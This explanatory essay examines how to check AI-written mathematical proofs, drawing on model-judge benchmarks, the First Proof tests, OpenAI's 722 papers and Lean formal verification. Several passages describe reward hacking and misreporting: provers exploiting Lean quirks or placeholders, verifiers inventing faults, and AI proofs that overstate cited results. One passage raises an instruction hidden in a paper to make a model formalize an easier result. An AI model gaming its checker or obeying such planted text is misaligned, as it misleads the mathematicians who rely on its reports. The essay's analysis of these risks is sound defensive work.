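### Why written proofs are hard to judge

A written proof leaves out most of its steps, and the reader has to decide whether each gap is harmless. For example, an author adding up an infinite table of numbers might switch from adding by rows to adding by columns without justifying the switch. This can change the total, although it never does in a finite table.

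| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | … | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | … | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | … | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 |
| … | … | … | … | … | 0 |
| Column total | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | |

For some infinite tables of numbers, adding the row totals gives 0 but adding the column totals gives 1. Switching the order of summation is safe under certain conditions, for example if no entry is negative. An expert who sees this switch in a colleague's paper will often assume the colleague checked the conditions, but a language model may write the same step without checking them.

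Citations can hide gaps too. A continuous function on a closed interval has a largest value. If a proof applies this theorem to an interval without its endpoints, the citation is genuine and the theorem is true, but the step is wrong. For example, the function f(x) = x has no largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1. A reader can catch this error only by checking that the theorem's conditions hold, which in research can mean studying another long paper first.

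Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI-written proofs from early 2026 overstated real results they cited and had crucial mistakes buried in tedious calculations. Mohammed Abouzaid, a mathematician at Stanford University, found such proofs hard to check because nobody who understood the vocabulary would make those mistakes. Referees usually take fluent technical language as a sign that the author understands the subject, which misleads them when the author is a language model.

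Readers also disagree about how much detail a proof needs. In *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians whether a short calculus argument was a valid proof. The mathematicians were substantially divided, and applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians. Most who accepted it kept their verdict after hearing the objection others raised. A judge's error rate therefore depends partly on whose standard is used.

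### Errors in refereed mathematics

Nobody knows what share of published proofs are wrong. Journals print corrections, but only for mistakes that someone noticed and reported, which can take years. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and it was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The theorem is true, but the first proof still accepted today dates from 1976.

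Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, described two such errors in his own work. One was in a key lemma of a 1993 paper that other specialists had studied and used. He discovered it around 2000 while lecturing on the paper, with Pierre Deligne in the audience taking notes and checking every step. The lemma could not be fixed, but a weaker one was enough. The other error was in a paper he wrote with Mikhail Kapranov. Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to its main result in 1998, but Voevodsky continued to believe the result until 2013.

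These errors surfaced when someone explained the proof to a critical listener or found a result that contradicted it. Papers that people teach, cite and build on get far more of this scrutiny than papers that hardly anyone reads. The known errors in mathematics are therefore a biased sample, and a paper without a correction may just have had few readers.

The closest thing to a measured error rate is for theorem statements. Browning and colleagues formalized the statements of the main theorems in 50 papers from the *Annals of Mathematics* and found that 7 of the published statements lacked a necessary assumption. The sample is small, so the true rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. Most of the omissions were trivial, and the project did not check the proofs.

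Referees sometimes cannot be fully certain that a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales proved that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees, who reported after about four years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales and his collaborators removed the remaining doubt by completing a formal proof in 2014.

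### Early tests of model judges

The first systematic tests of models as judges used olympiad problems. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues had experts grade models' attempts at the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. When models graded the same attempts, they gave scores up to 20 times as high as the experts' scores. Within months, models were earning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so these figures are out of date.

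*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected human verdicts on more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model judge in the study, agreed with the human verdict on about 85% of the proofs it judged. A second human agreed with the first about 90% of the time. If human graders err independently and equally often, 90% agreement means that each is wrong on about 5% of the proofs. So the human grader was probably wrong in some of the disagreements counted against the model.

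Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of how often a judge accepts wrong proofs. If half of the test proofs are correct, a judge that accepts 95% of the correct proofs and 25% of the wrong ones is 85% accurate, and so is a judge that accepts 75% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. The second judge is much safer on hard problems, where most drafts are wrong. Current models are more like the first, since *AdvancedMathBench* found them better at accepting valid proofs than at rejecting invalid ones.

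Other benchmarks ask the judge to find the mistake. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. For each one, the judge must name the first wrong step or state that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, a on the flawed solutions and b on the sound ones:

> score = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that approves everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0. A judge with a = 0.6 and b = 0.9 scores 0.72, slightly below the ordinary average of a and b, which is 0.75. The benchmark also shows that a right answer is poor evidence of a sound argument. In its hardest group of problems, about half of the solutions with the right answer contained a wrong step.

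### Training a model to check its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learned both to write proofs and to judge them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had experts score proofs that a model wrote for problems from mathematics competitions. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. A second model, the verifier, learned to describe the faults in a proof and predict its score.

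A verifier rewarded only for predicting the right score receives the full reward for giving 0 to a proof that deserves 0, even if it invents a fault and overlooks the real one. DeepSeek therefore trained a third model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. After DeepSeek added this model's feedback to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its score predictions stayed as accurate.

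The proof-writing model then trained against the verifier. It had to assess its own proof, and part of its reward depended on the honesty of that assessment, so it earned more reward by admitting a fault than by hiding it. In the most demanding tests, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs, ran 64 checks on each and revised the best ones. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

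As the proofs improved, DeepSeek needed new examples that were hard to judge, and it eventually let the models label them. If several checks found a fault and further checks confirmed it, the proof got a low score. If no check found a genuine fault, the proof counted as correct. This saves human labor, but a flawed proof enters the training data as correct if every check misses its mistake. Experts who grade the final proofs can find the kinds of mistakes that the checks miss, but only on the problems they grade.

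### First Proof

Olympiad problems have short solutions and clear marking schemes. For research mathematics, the best public evidence comes from First Proof, a series of tests run by mathematicians. The problems come from the mathematicians' own unpublished work, so a model cannot have seen the solutions in training.

In the first round, in February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas and gave everyone a week to prove them. According to Scientific American, five of OpenAI's proofs and six by Google DeepMind's Aletheia appeared to be correct, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's. Each company solved several problems that the other missed, and together they seem to have at least partly solved eight. In the organizers' own trials, the best publicly available models had proved only two. Amateurs and professionals who had several models check one another's work added one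 more.

OpenAI at first believed that a sixth proof was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and outside analysis. Both companies used systems that outsiders could not run, so the organizers could not confirm how much human help went into the answers. The organizers had also underestimated how much work it would take to check the answers.

For the second round, the organizers ran the systems themselves and paid experts to grade the answers. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that the graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that normally takes a journal half a year or more. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some answers were borderline, so the scores are ranges. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University,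 got six or seven of the ten problems right, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five.

Some failures were easier to detect than others. Johannes Schmitt of the ETH team told reporters that the models sometimes never found the key idea, and sometimes had the right approach but could not complete the details (王, 2026, *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉*). The second kind of failure is harder to grade, because an expert who recognizes the plan may fill in the missing part without noticing.

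In the third round, held in October 2026, each system had 24 hours and no human input, and about thirty experts graded the results. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) describes the grading as double-blind, with separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work. First Proof (2026) also introduced negative marks for wrong answers, so that a system would do better to return nothing than to guess.

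| Round | System | Correct out of ten | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Aletheia (Google DeepMind) | 6, one disputed | not published |
| February | OpenAI internal model | 5 | not published |
| June | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 or 7 | $3,200 |
| June | ChatGPT-5.5 Pro | 4 or 5 | $117 |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | $1,888 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| October | Humanize, using the open model Kimi K3 | 0 | about $2,000 |

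ProofCouncil uses OpenAI's models to write proofs, and models from several companies to criticize and improve them. In October it got two more of ten problems right than GPT-6 Astra did alone, at 52 times the cost. The model judges may have caused the improvement, but ten problems are too few to show it. A system that solves 80% of such problems would, by chance, score at least 9 out of 10 about 38% of the time and at most 7 about 32% of the time.

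Even with the extra checking, ProofCouncil gave one wrong answer. Humanize did much worse, with major errors in every answer it submitted. Despite the penalty for guessing, only Anthropic's entry, Siege, left some problems unanswered.

Correct proofs could still be hard to use. The graders found the citations adequate in 4 of Astra's 10 solutions and 7 of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers got negative average marks for exposition. Poor citations also make readers more likely to accept a wrong proof, because a reader who can't find the original theorem can't check whether the proof meets its conditions.

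First Proof's graders had two advantages that a referee of new results lacks. They knew that each problem had a solution, and they had a human proof of at most twelve pages to compare with the answers.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) describes them as 372 "families" of related results in 17 fields. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

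The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, involving Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional spaces.

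A wrong sign can invalidate a proof when the argument needs two terms to add rather than cancel. Suppose a construction works only if a quantity is not zero, and the author calculates it as c + c = 2c. If the second term should have had a minus sign, the quantity is c − c = 0 and the construction fails. Proofs in other papers that rely on the construction fail too, however careful the rest of the work is. The theorems may still be true, but they need new proofs.

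The withdrawn papers had no Lean code, so no kernel could stop the error from spreading. Other papers in the release also build on one another. One gives a negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, meaning that no method can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this paper depends on two other new results in the release that no one had confirmed at the time. If each of the three papers has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument holds with probability 0.95³, or about 86%.

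A widely used result is worth formalizing first. Four other papers in the release cite the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It came with a Lean proof, and an outsider reproduced the check. The formal statement is only nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so a misstatement would have been hard to hide.

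OpenAI also revised 14 papers. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, lists repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and an outdated citation. A spokesperson called this an iterative process, as with other research manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues agree that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics. The number of revisions is a poor measure of error because it counts a clarified assumption the same as a repaired proof. Five weeks after the release, Buzzard still counted three withdrawn papers.

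### How many of the papers Lean had checked

Accounts of the release seem to disagree about how much of it was formal. Leech and colleagues give 42%, Actu Alt Plus gives 22%, and Buzzard gives about 45%.

The first two figures describe almost the same set of results. The 42% is about 156 of the 372 families, and the 22% is 162 of the 722 papers, those whose main result Lean had checked. The counts may differ slightly because some families include more than one such paper. A family contains about two papers on average, so it can have a checked main result and still include a paper that nobody has formalized. Buzzard's figure covers papers with any Lean code, including code that omits the main theorem.

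A reader who wants to use a theorem from a particular paper needs to know whether Lean checked that theorem, so these percentages don't matter much to them. The total also changes over time, because OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them.

### Why the known errors give only a lower bound

Three of the 560 papers without a checked main result were withdrawn, or about 0.5%. This can't serve as an estimate of the error rate, because it counts only mistakes that someone found and OpenAI acknowledged. It excludes any errors in papers that no expert has read.

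Suppose experts have carefully read a tenth of the papers, and a careful reader finds a fatal error half the time. Each fatal error then has a 5% chance of turning up, so one known error suggests about 20 in total. The range around this guess is wide. A single discovery would be unsurprising with any total from 1 to about 110. (The three withdrawals count here as one discovery, because they have the same cause.)

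The number of attempts is another reason for caution. Suppose OpenAI's model really solved 335 of its 4,000 problems, and 1% of its failures produced a wrong proof that passed the company's checks. Those 37 wrong results would bring the total to 372. Lean would have rejected any such proof in the families with a formal main result, so all 37 would be among the other 216, about one in six of them. The 335 and the 1% are invented, but they show how a check that rarely fails can still leave many errors when a model attempts thousands of hard problems.

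A random audit would give a much better estimate. If experts checked 60 unformalized papers chosen at random and found no fatal errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such papers had one, because at a 5% rate the chance of finding none would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This assumes the experts catch every fatal error. If they caught only half, the same result would rule out only rates above about 10%. Random selection matters because volunteers tend to choose famous problems and short papers.

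The main limit on checking these proofs is experts' time. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians describe OpenAI's papers as sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations, and invite volunteers to improve them and review the changes. Another group of professional mathematicians, quoted by 金融界, objected to the release itself. They called the simultaneous publication of more than 700 documents a display of power and urged colleagues to stop working with the company. If mathematicians follow that appeal, fewer people will be looking for errors.

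### Checking a proof that cannot yet be formalized

The website that collects Paul Erdős's problems developed guidance on AI-written proofs after receiving them for some time. In February 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao recommended this guidance for AI proofs in general and drew particular attention to Lean. He warned that Lean code written by an AI without an expert's supervision could be "unsatisfactory or even worthless", because it may add axioms or misstate the theorem. A user who can't produce a complete formal proof can still formalize part of the argument.

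The lemmas most worth formalizing are those most likely to be wrong. Suppose a proof has 36 routine lemmas, each with a 0.1% chance of error, and 4 new ones, each with a 10% chance. If the errors are independent, the whole proof is right with probability 0.999³⁶ × 0.9⁴, or 63%. Formalizing the four new lemmas raises this to 96%, while formalizing the 36 routine ones raises it only to 66%. This assumes the user knows which lemmas are risky. A calculation that looks too dull to check is also worth formalizing, because model-written proofs have had mistakes hidden in such calculations.

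The formal version of a lemma must also match the way the written proof uses it. If a bound is proved in Lean for bounded functions but the written proof applies it to an unbounded one, the formal proof does not justify that step. The user can check this by copying the formal statement back into the argument and confirming that every condition holds wherever the lemma is used.

Formalizing only the main structure of a proof can also help. The user states the difficult lemmas in Lean as assumptions and proves that together they imply the theorem. This shows whether the lemmas are enough to prove the theorem before anyone spends months on the details, and it gives an exact list of the assumptions a person still needs to check. They need careful reading because a single false assumption can make the implication worthless.

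Numerical tests can quickly expose wrong signs and factors. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the false factorization x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1)². Substituting x = 2 reveals the error, because the left side is 3 and the right side is 9. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so a random whole number from 1 to a million would expose any such mistake with probability at least 99.9997%.

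Most theorems lack such a guarantee. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that for every n from 2 up, at least half of the whole numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The first exception is n = 906,150,257, so a test of the first 900 million cases would have found none. A failed test disproves a statement, but a long run of successes may only mean that the exceptions are large. Testing individual lemmas at extreme values, such as 0, 1 or an empty set, is therefore more useful than testing the final theorem on thousands of typical cases.

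The remaining steps need readers who have not already accepted the argument. Each reader, whether a person or a model, should get the statement and the proof without earlier verdicts and write out the missing steps, much as Deligne did with his notes. A new session with a model from another company is less likely to repeat the author's mistakes, although models from different companies also share errors. Asking for the exact step that fails gives a person something definite to check, which a bare verdict of "correct" does not. A reader can also try to prove a doubtful lemma without looking at the author's proof. If the new proof uses a different method, a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

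Two readers who work separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a long manuscript, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second reader found 4 of the 12 errors the first reader found, which suggests the second reader catches about a third of all errors. The 10 errors on the second list would then be a third of the total, so the manuscript has about 30. The two lists contain 18 different errors, which leaves about 12 that neither reader found. If both readers tend to overlook the same subtle mistakes, the number missed is higher than this estimate.

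## Deciding how much certainty to claim

A user with an accepted proof still has to decide what to tell other people about the theorem. With a formal proof, the informal claim can lack support in four ways. The formal statement may be unfaithful, the theorem may rest on an assumption that nobody noticed, the kernels may have accepted an invalid proof, or the compiler or hardware may have failed. If none of these happened, the claim follows from the standard axioms. Therefore

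> P(claim unsupported) ≤ P(unfaithful statement) + P(unnoticed assumption) + P(false acceptance by the kernels) + P(compiler or hardware fault).

The sum of the faults' probabilities is an upper limit on the chance of at least one fault, even when the faults are related. If two faults each have a probability of 1% and always occur together, the chance of at least one is 1%, but the sum is 2%. If they never occur together, the sum is exact. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a true theorem has a bad proof.

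### A worked estimate for a checked proof

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. The middle column describes a theorem with a short statement in Mathlib's own terms. Experts have read the statement, and several kernels have rechecked the proof. The right column describes a theorem whose AI-written statement needs thousands of lines of new definitions, and whose proof only Lean's official kernel has checked.

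| Fault | Short statement, several kernels | Long statement, one kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful statement | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Unnoticed assumption | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| False acceptance by the kernels | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Compiler or hardware fault | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Upper limit on the total | about 1 in 900 | about 6% |

The risk of an unfaithful statement makes up 90% of the total risk of error for the short statement and 83% for the long one. Perfect kernels and hardware would lower the long statement's total risk of 6% by about a hundredth of a percentage point, while a careful reader who halved the chance of an unfaithful statement would lower it to 3.5%.

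*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) shows that checking a proof with extra kernels does little to catch a misstated theorem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis deliberately misstated it in Lean, in effect asking for primes p and q with p + q − n = 0. Lean returns 0 when a subtraction of natural numbers would give a negative result, so 3 + 3 − 20 = 0, and p = q = 3 satisfies the condition for every even n from 6 up. All six kernel checks in an online version of comparator correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement is true.

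An unnoticed assumption is unlikely only if someone has checked for one. In the audit of DeepSeek's prover, 19 of 44 compiled proofs relied on a placeholder, so a user who didn't check the axiom list would have had to put that chance at 43%. Openly declared axioms also lower trust. Rute (2025) reckons that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust, so three would make it eight times as hard.

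Compiler and hardware faults are rare, but repeating a check on similar equipment may not reveal them. Early Pentium processors all made the same errors in certain divisions, so a second computer with the same chip would have given the same wrong result. The string function that Trail of Bits used for its fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would have malfunctioned on any machine with that version of Lean. According to de Moura, Lean's recheck command can also run a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory.

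The sum does not include the model's sampling probabilities. If a model drew each of a proof's 1,000 tokens with probability 0.5, its chance of writing that exact text was about 10⁻³⁰¹, but this has no bearing on whether the statement is faithful or the kernels are sound. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a Lean proof to a cryptographic certificate, which a verifier checks in the same way whether a person, a tactic or an AI produced it.

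### Why average error rates can be too low

Sampling can still affect the estimate indirectly, because it determines which files reach the checker. Suppose a kernel wrongly accepts one file in 10 million, and a model submits 5,000 files for each problem. The chance of a false acceptance is about 1 in 2,000 per problem. If the problems are exercises and the search finds a genuine proof for half of them, about one acceptance in 1,000 is false. If the same kernel checks famous open problems and the search finds a genuine proof for one in 1,000, about one acceptance in three is false. A fallible judge's approvals also become less trustworthy on hard problems, because genuine proofs are rarer.

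The error rate per file may also be higher than past experience suggests. If a kernel has checked a million proofs by honest authors and never accepted a bad one, its error rate on such proofs is probably below 3 in a million. But this record is a poor guide to files that an honest author would never write. Ordinary Lean commands could not trigger the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", so no number of ordinary proofs would have exposed it.

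Training can raise the rate further. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts a file earns as much for a trick as for a proof, so a trick that works once becomes more likely in later drafts. De Moura warns in his slides, *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, that reinforcement learning agents "will exploit every shortcut". But at the end of 2025, Rute described AI proofs that exploit Lean's quirks as rare.

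People disagree about how long this will last. In *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, one party to a wager predicts that within a year, an incorrect Lean "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. The Collatz "disproof" did not come close to meeting that condition, because anyone who reviewed the code, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat.

A user should therefore assume a higher kernel error rate after a long search, or when the prover was trained on the kernel's results. If the kernel figure for the short statement rose from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, it would be about nine times the other three figures combined. A final check with a kernel that was not used in the search or training lowers the figure again.

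### The same estimate for an unformalized proof

For a proof that exists only in words, the estimate depends directly on how many of the model's drafts are correct. The table shows what happens when three readers check 1,000 drafts in turn, again with illustrative figures. A model judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. A second model, which misses some of the same errors as the first, accepts 90% of the remaining correct proofs and half of the remaining wrong ones. A specialist then accepts 95% of the correct proofs that are left and 20% of the wrong ones.

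| | 1 draft in 5 is correct | 1 draft in 50 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All drafts | 200 correct, 800 wrong | 20 correct, 980 wrong |
| After one model judge | 180 correct, 80 wrong | 18 correct, 98 wrong |
| After a second model judge | 162 correct, 40 wrong | 16 correct, 49 wrong |
| After a specialist | 154 correct, 8 wrong | 15 correct, 10 wrong |

With the same three readers, about 5% of the accepted proofs are wrong in one case and about 40% in the other. Someone who sees only one accepted proof can't tell which case applies, because nobody knows what share of a model's drafts are correct on a previously unsolved problem. Errors in recent results that the proof cites would raise the risk in both cases.

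### Wording that fits the evidence

A percentage would suggest that someone had measured the error rate. It is more useful to tell readers what people and programs have checked.

| Evidence | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| Experts have read the formal statement, the proof uses only the standard axioms, and independent kernels accept it | "We have a proof of the theorem, and Lean has checked it." |
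| Lean accepts the proof, but nobody has compared the formal statement with the claim | "Lean accepts a proof of the attached formal statement. We have not confirmed that it matches the theorem." |
| The formal statement is faithful, but the written proof takes different steps | "Lean has checked the theorem but not the argument in this paper." |
| Specialists have read the whole written proof | "Two specialists read the whole proof and found no error." |
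| Only models have judged the written proof | "This is a candidate proof. Model reviewers found no error, and no specialist has read it." |

A claim about Lean should also name the version, the axioms and the kernels, so that others can repeat the check.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects that OpenAI's problems counted as "solved" on release day, before mathematicians had a chance to check the solutions. "Candidate proof" would have been a safer description of the papers that came without Lean code.

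### Computer proofs and random tests

Philosophers were debating how far to trust computer results in mathematics long before language models wrote proofs. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, trace the debate to the four-colour theorem (4CT). In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that relied on a computer to check a large number of cases. Two years later, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that "no mathematician has seen a proof of the 4CT". He held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a person can grasp and verify it as a whole. He considered the computer run an experiment, which made the theorem a matter of empirical evidence.

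Surveyability turns out to exclude too much. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages by many authors, and no individual can survey it all. Even the mathematicians involved expect it to contain errors, but they believe that experts could easily fix them. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in 1980 that ordinary proofs also depend on an empirical assumption, that people did the calculations correctly. (Tanswell and Berg aren't entirely convinced that the four-colour cases are beyond human patience. There are 1,482 of them, and the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.)

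Mathematicians came to accept the four-colour proof, but they still don't count a successful Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime. Reliability can't explain the difference, because with enough rounds the test is less likely to be wrong than a long published proof. Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2009 that a proof must be transferable, meaning that an expert becomes convinced just by considering its steps.

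The number 91 is an example of what he had in mind. It is not prime, but it passes the test for 18 of the 90 possible choices of b. A dishonest author could publish those 18 choices, and a reader who repeated the calculations would see 91 pass every time. If the choices had been random, the probability of 18 passes in a row would have been below one in a trillion. The reader therefore has to know how the author chose the numbers, which the calculations don't show.

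Don Fallis has argued since 1997 that mathematicians have no good epistemic reason to reject probabilistic proofs altogether. In a 2011 reply to Easwaran, he accepted that the mathematical community's goals matter as well as those of individuals, but denied that transferability justifies a complete ban. His position is reasonable for someone who only needs to know whether a number is prime. Readers can also choose their own random numbers, so they need not trust the author.

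A Lean proof is closer to the four-colour proof than to a primality test. If the kernel is sound, any file it accepts is valid however the author found it, and anyone can check the file on another machine. But if the kernel has a bug, how the file was found matters, because a search that keeps whatever the kernel accepts can end up with a rare invalid proof, much as the dishonest author ends up with the 18 choices that make 91 pass as prime.

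### Tanswell and Berg's objections

Tanswell and Berg argue that proofs by language models can't give proper mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They start from a puzzle about rules that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A model learns from finitely many examples, and many different rules fit the same examples. Kripke's example is "quus", an operation that agrees with addition until the numbers get larger than any that people have yet added. Similarly, a model could have learned a rule under which 2 + 2 = 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it equals 5. Past success can't rule this out, so it is only probabilistic evidence that the next proof is correct.

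This is a good reason not to accept a proof merely because the model has been right before. It is a much weaker objection once a kernel checks the proof. Lean's definition of addition stays the same throughout, so a model that wrote 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389 would get an error message.

Tanswell and Berg reply that a model may first have to translate the written proof into Lean, and that its translation may be deviant too. Lean could then approve something trivial or circular. Someone could even hide an instruction in a paper telling the model to formalize an easier result. These risks are real if the model also translates the theorem's statement, but users can avoid them by writing the formal statement themselves or taking it from a source that experts have reviewed. That is easy for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which takes nine lines, but the objection is much stronger for the classification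 of finite simple groups, which needs thousands of lines of definitions.

Tanswell and Berg also argue that human checkers are bad at constant vigilance and will probably get worse at it as errors become rarer. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a person who merely watches over a machine's work a "reverse centaur", as opposed to a "centaur", who uses the machine as an assistant. Tanswell and Berg also share Abouzaid's concern that models make mistakes no competent author would make.

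Referees plausibly become less vigilant when wrong proofs are rare, but the proofs they accept need not become less reliable. Suppose a referee catches 90% of wrong proofs when 30% of all proofs are wrong, but only half of them when 1% are wrong. The share of all proofs that are wrong and get past the referee still falls from 3% to 0.5%. Accepted proofs would become less reliable only if checking deteriorated faster than the proofs improved.

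Tanswell and Berg could accept all this and still hold that high reliability is the wrong kind of justification. They compare Lean's check of a translated proof to the computer check of the four-colour theorem, which they also think falls short of proper mathematical justification. So anyone who considers the four-colour theorem proved has little reason not to say the same of a theorem checked in Lean, provided the Lean statement is known to match the original.

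### Whether human proofs are any more certain

One reply to these doubts is that human proofs are only probably correct too. Mathematicians rarely trace a result back to the axioms. In *Proof in the Time of Machines*, Granville (2023) describes them as building on results that they assume and hope are correct, or at least correctable.

Tanswell and Berg argue that mathematicians share a biology, a culture and a long record of agreeing on how to use their concepts, so deviations are rare and easy to correct. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, Rute and colleagues, 2025), an online exchange among Lean users, Riehl gives a more practical version of this argument, that a human proof has more evidence behind it than its text shows. Mathematicians can often supply the missing arguments, and the theorem is often true even if the written proof contains a mistake.

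Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, suggest that although a misplaced sign can invalidate a long calculation, a repair is more likely to work if the proof has a clear strategy that resembles earlier successful ones. Experienced readers get a sense of this before they check any details, and Klowden and Tao call it the proof's "smell". Fluent writing by a model can make that first impression wrong.

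The reply therefore works much better for formal proofs than for informal ones. A formal proof has no gaps that depend on the author's good judgment, and if its statement is short and well reviewed, it is probably safer to rely on than an ordinary paper. If a model writes an informal proof that nobody reads, no kernel has checked it and no mathematician has understood it, so the fact that human authors make mistakes is no reason to accept it.

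Riehl proposes deliberately holding AI-generated mathematics to a higher standard that includes formal verification. In the same exchange, Timothy Chow worried that this would encourage people to lie about using AI, because admitting it could mean months of work with a proof assistant. That was a serious objection in November 2025, but it is much weaker now that formalization is faster. Hales (2026) writes in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of his sphere-packing theorem took about 20 work-years. Claude has since formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

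### Believing a theorem without knowing why it holds

Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes in accepting as knowledge only what he has convinced himself of. One of his examples, from the mathematician David Bessis, is the claim that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Someone who tries to imagine a third point soon sees why there can't be one, which they wouldn't learn from being told that Lean accepts the claim.

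By this standard, most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they cite. Few number theorists have worked through all of Wiles's proof, but when the rest use it, they rely on people who have understood it. When OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, almost nobody outside the company seems to have understood it, so outsiders who believed the theorem had to rely on a program's check of the proof instead of a colleague's understanding. As a result, fewer people can explain the proof or adapt it to another problem, though the theorem is no less likely to be true.

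Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read, criticize, generalize and absorb its proof. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), De Millo and Lipton apply this view to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call "industrial pollution" of mathematics. They argue that so many unreadable proofs will exhaust limited human attention before anyone can separate the good results from the rest.

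This is a strong argument about the papers without a formal proof, since each needs expert readers just to find out whether it is right. A formal proof saves attention, because readers can check the statement and skip the search for errors. They still have to decide, without help from Lean, whether the result is worth learning. DeMillo and Lipton also name specification as a fatal weakness of automated proof. The risk of a bad specification is the largest in the estimate for a checked proof, but it is hardly a fatal weakness when the statement is nine lines long.

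Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability as a support for science and civilization, and formal proofs serve that goal whether or not anyone enjoys reading them. Klowden and Tao want more than reliability, and warn of "odorless" proofs that pass every formal test but give little idea of why the theorem holds or where else the method might work.

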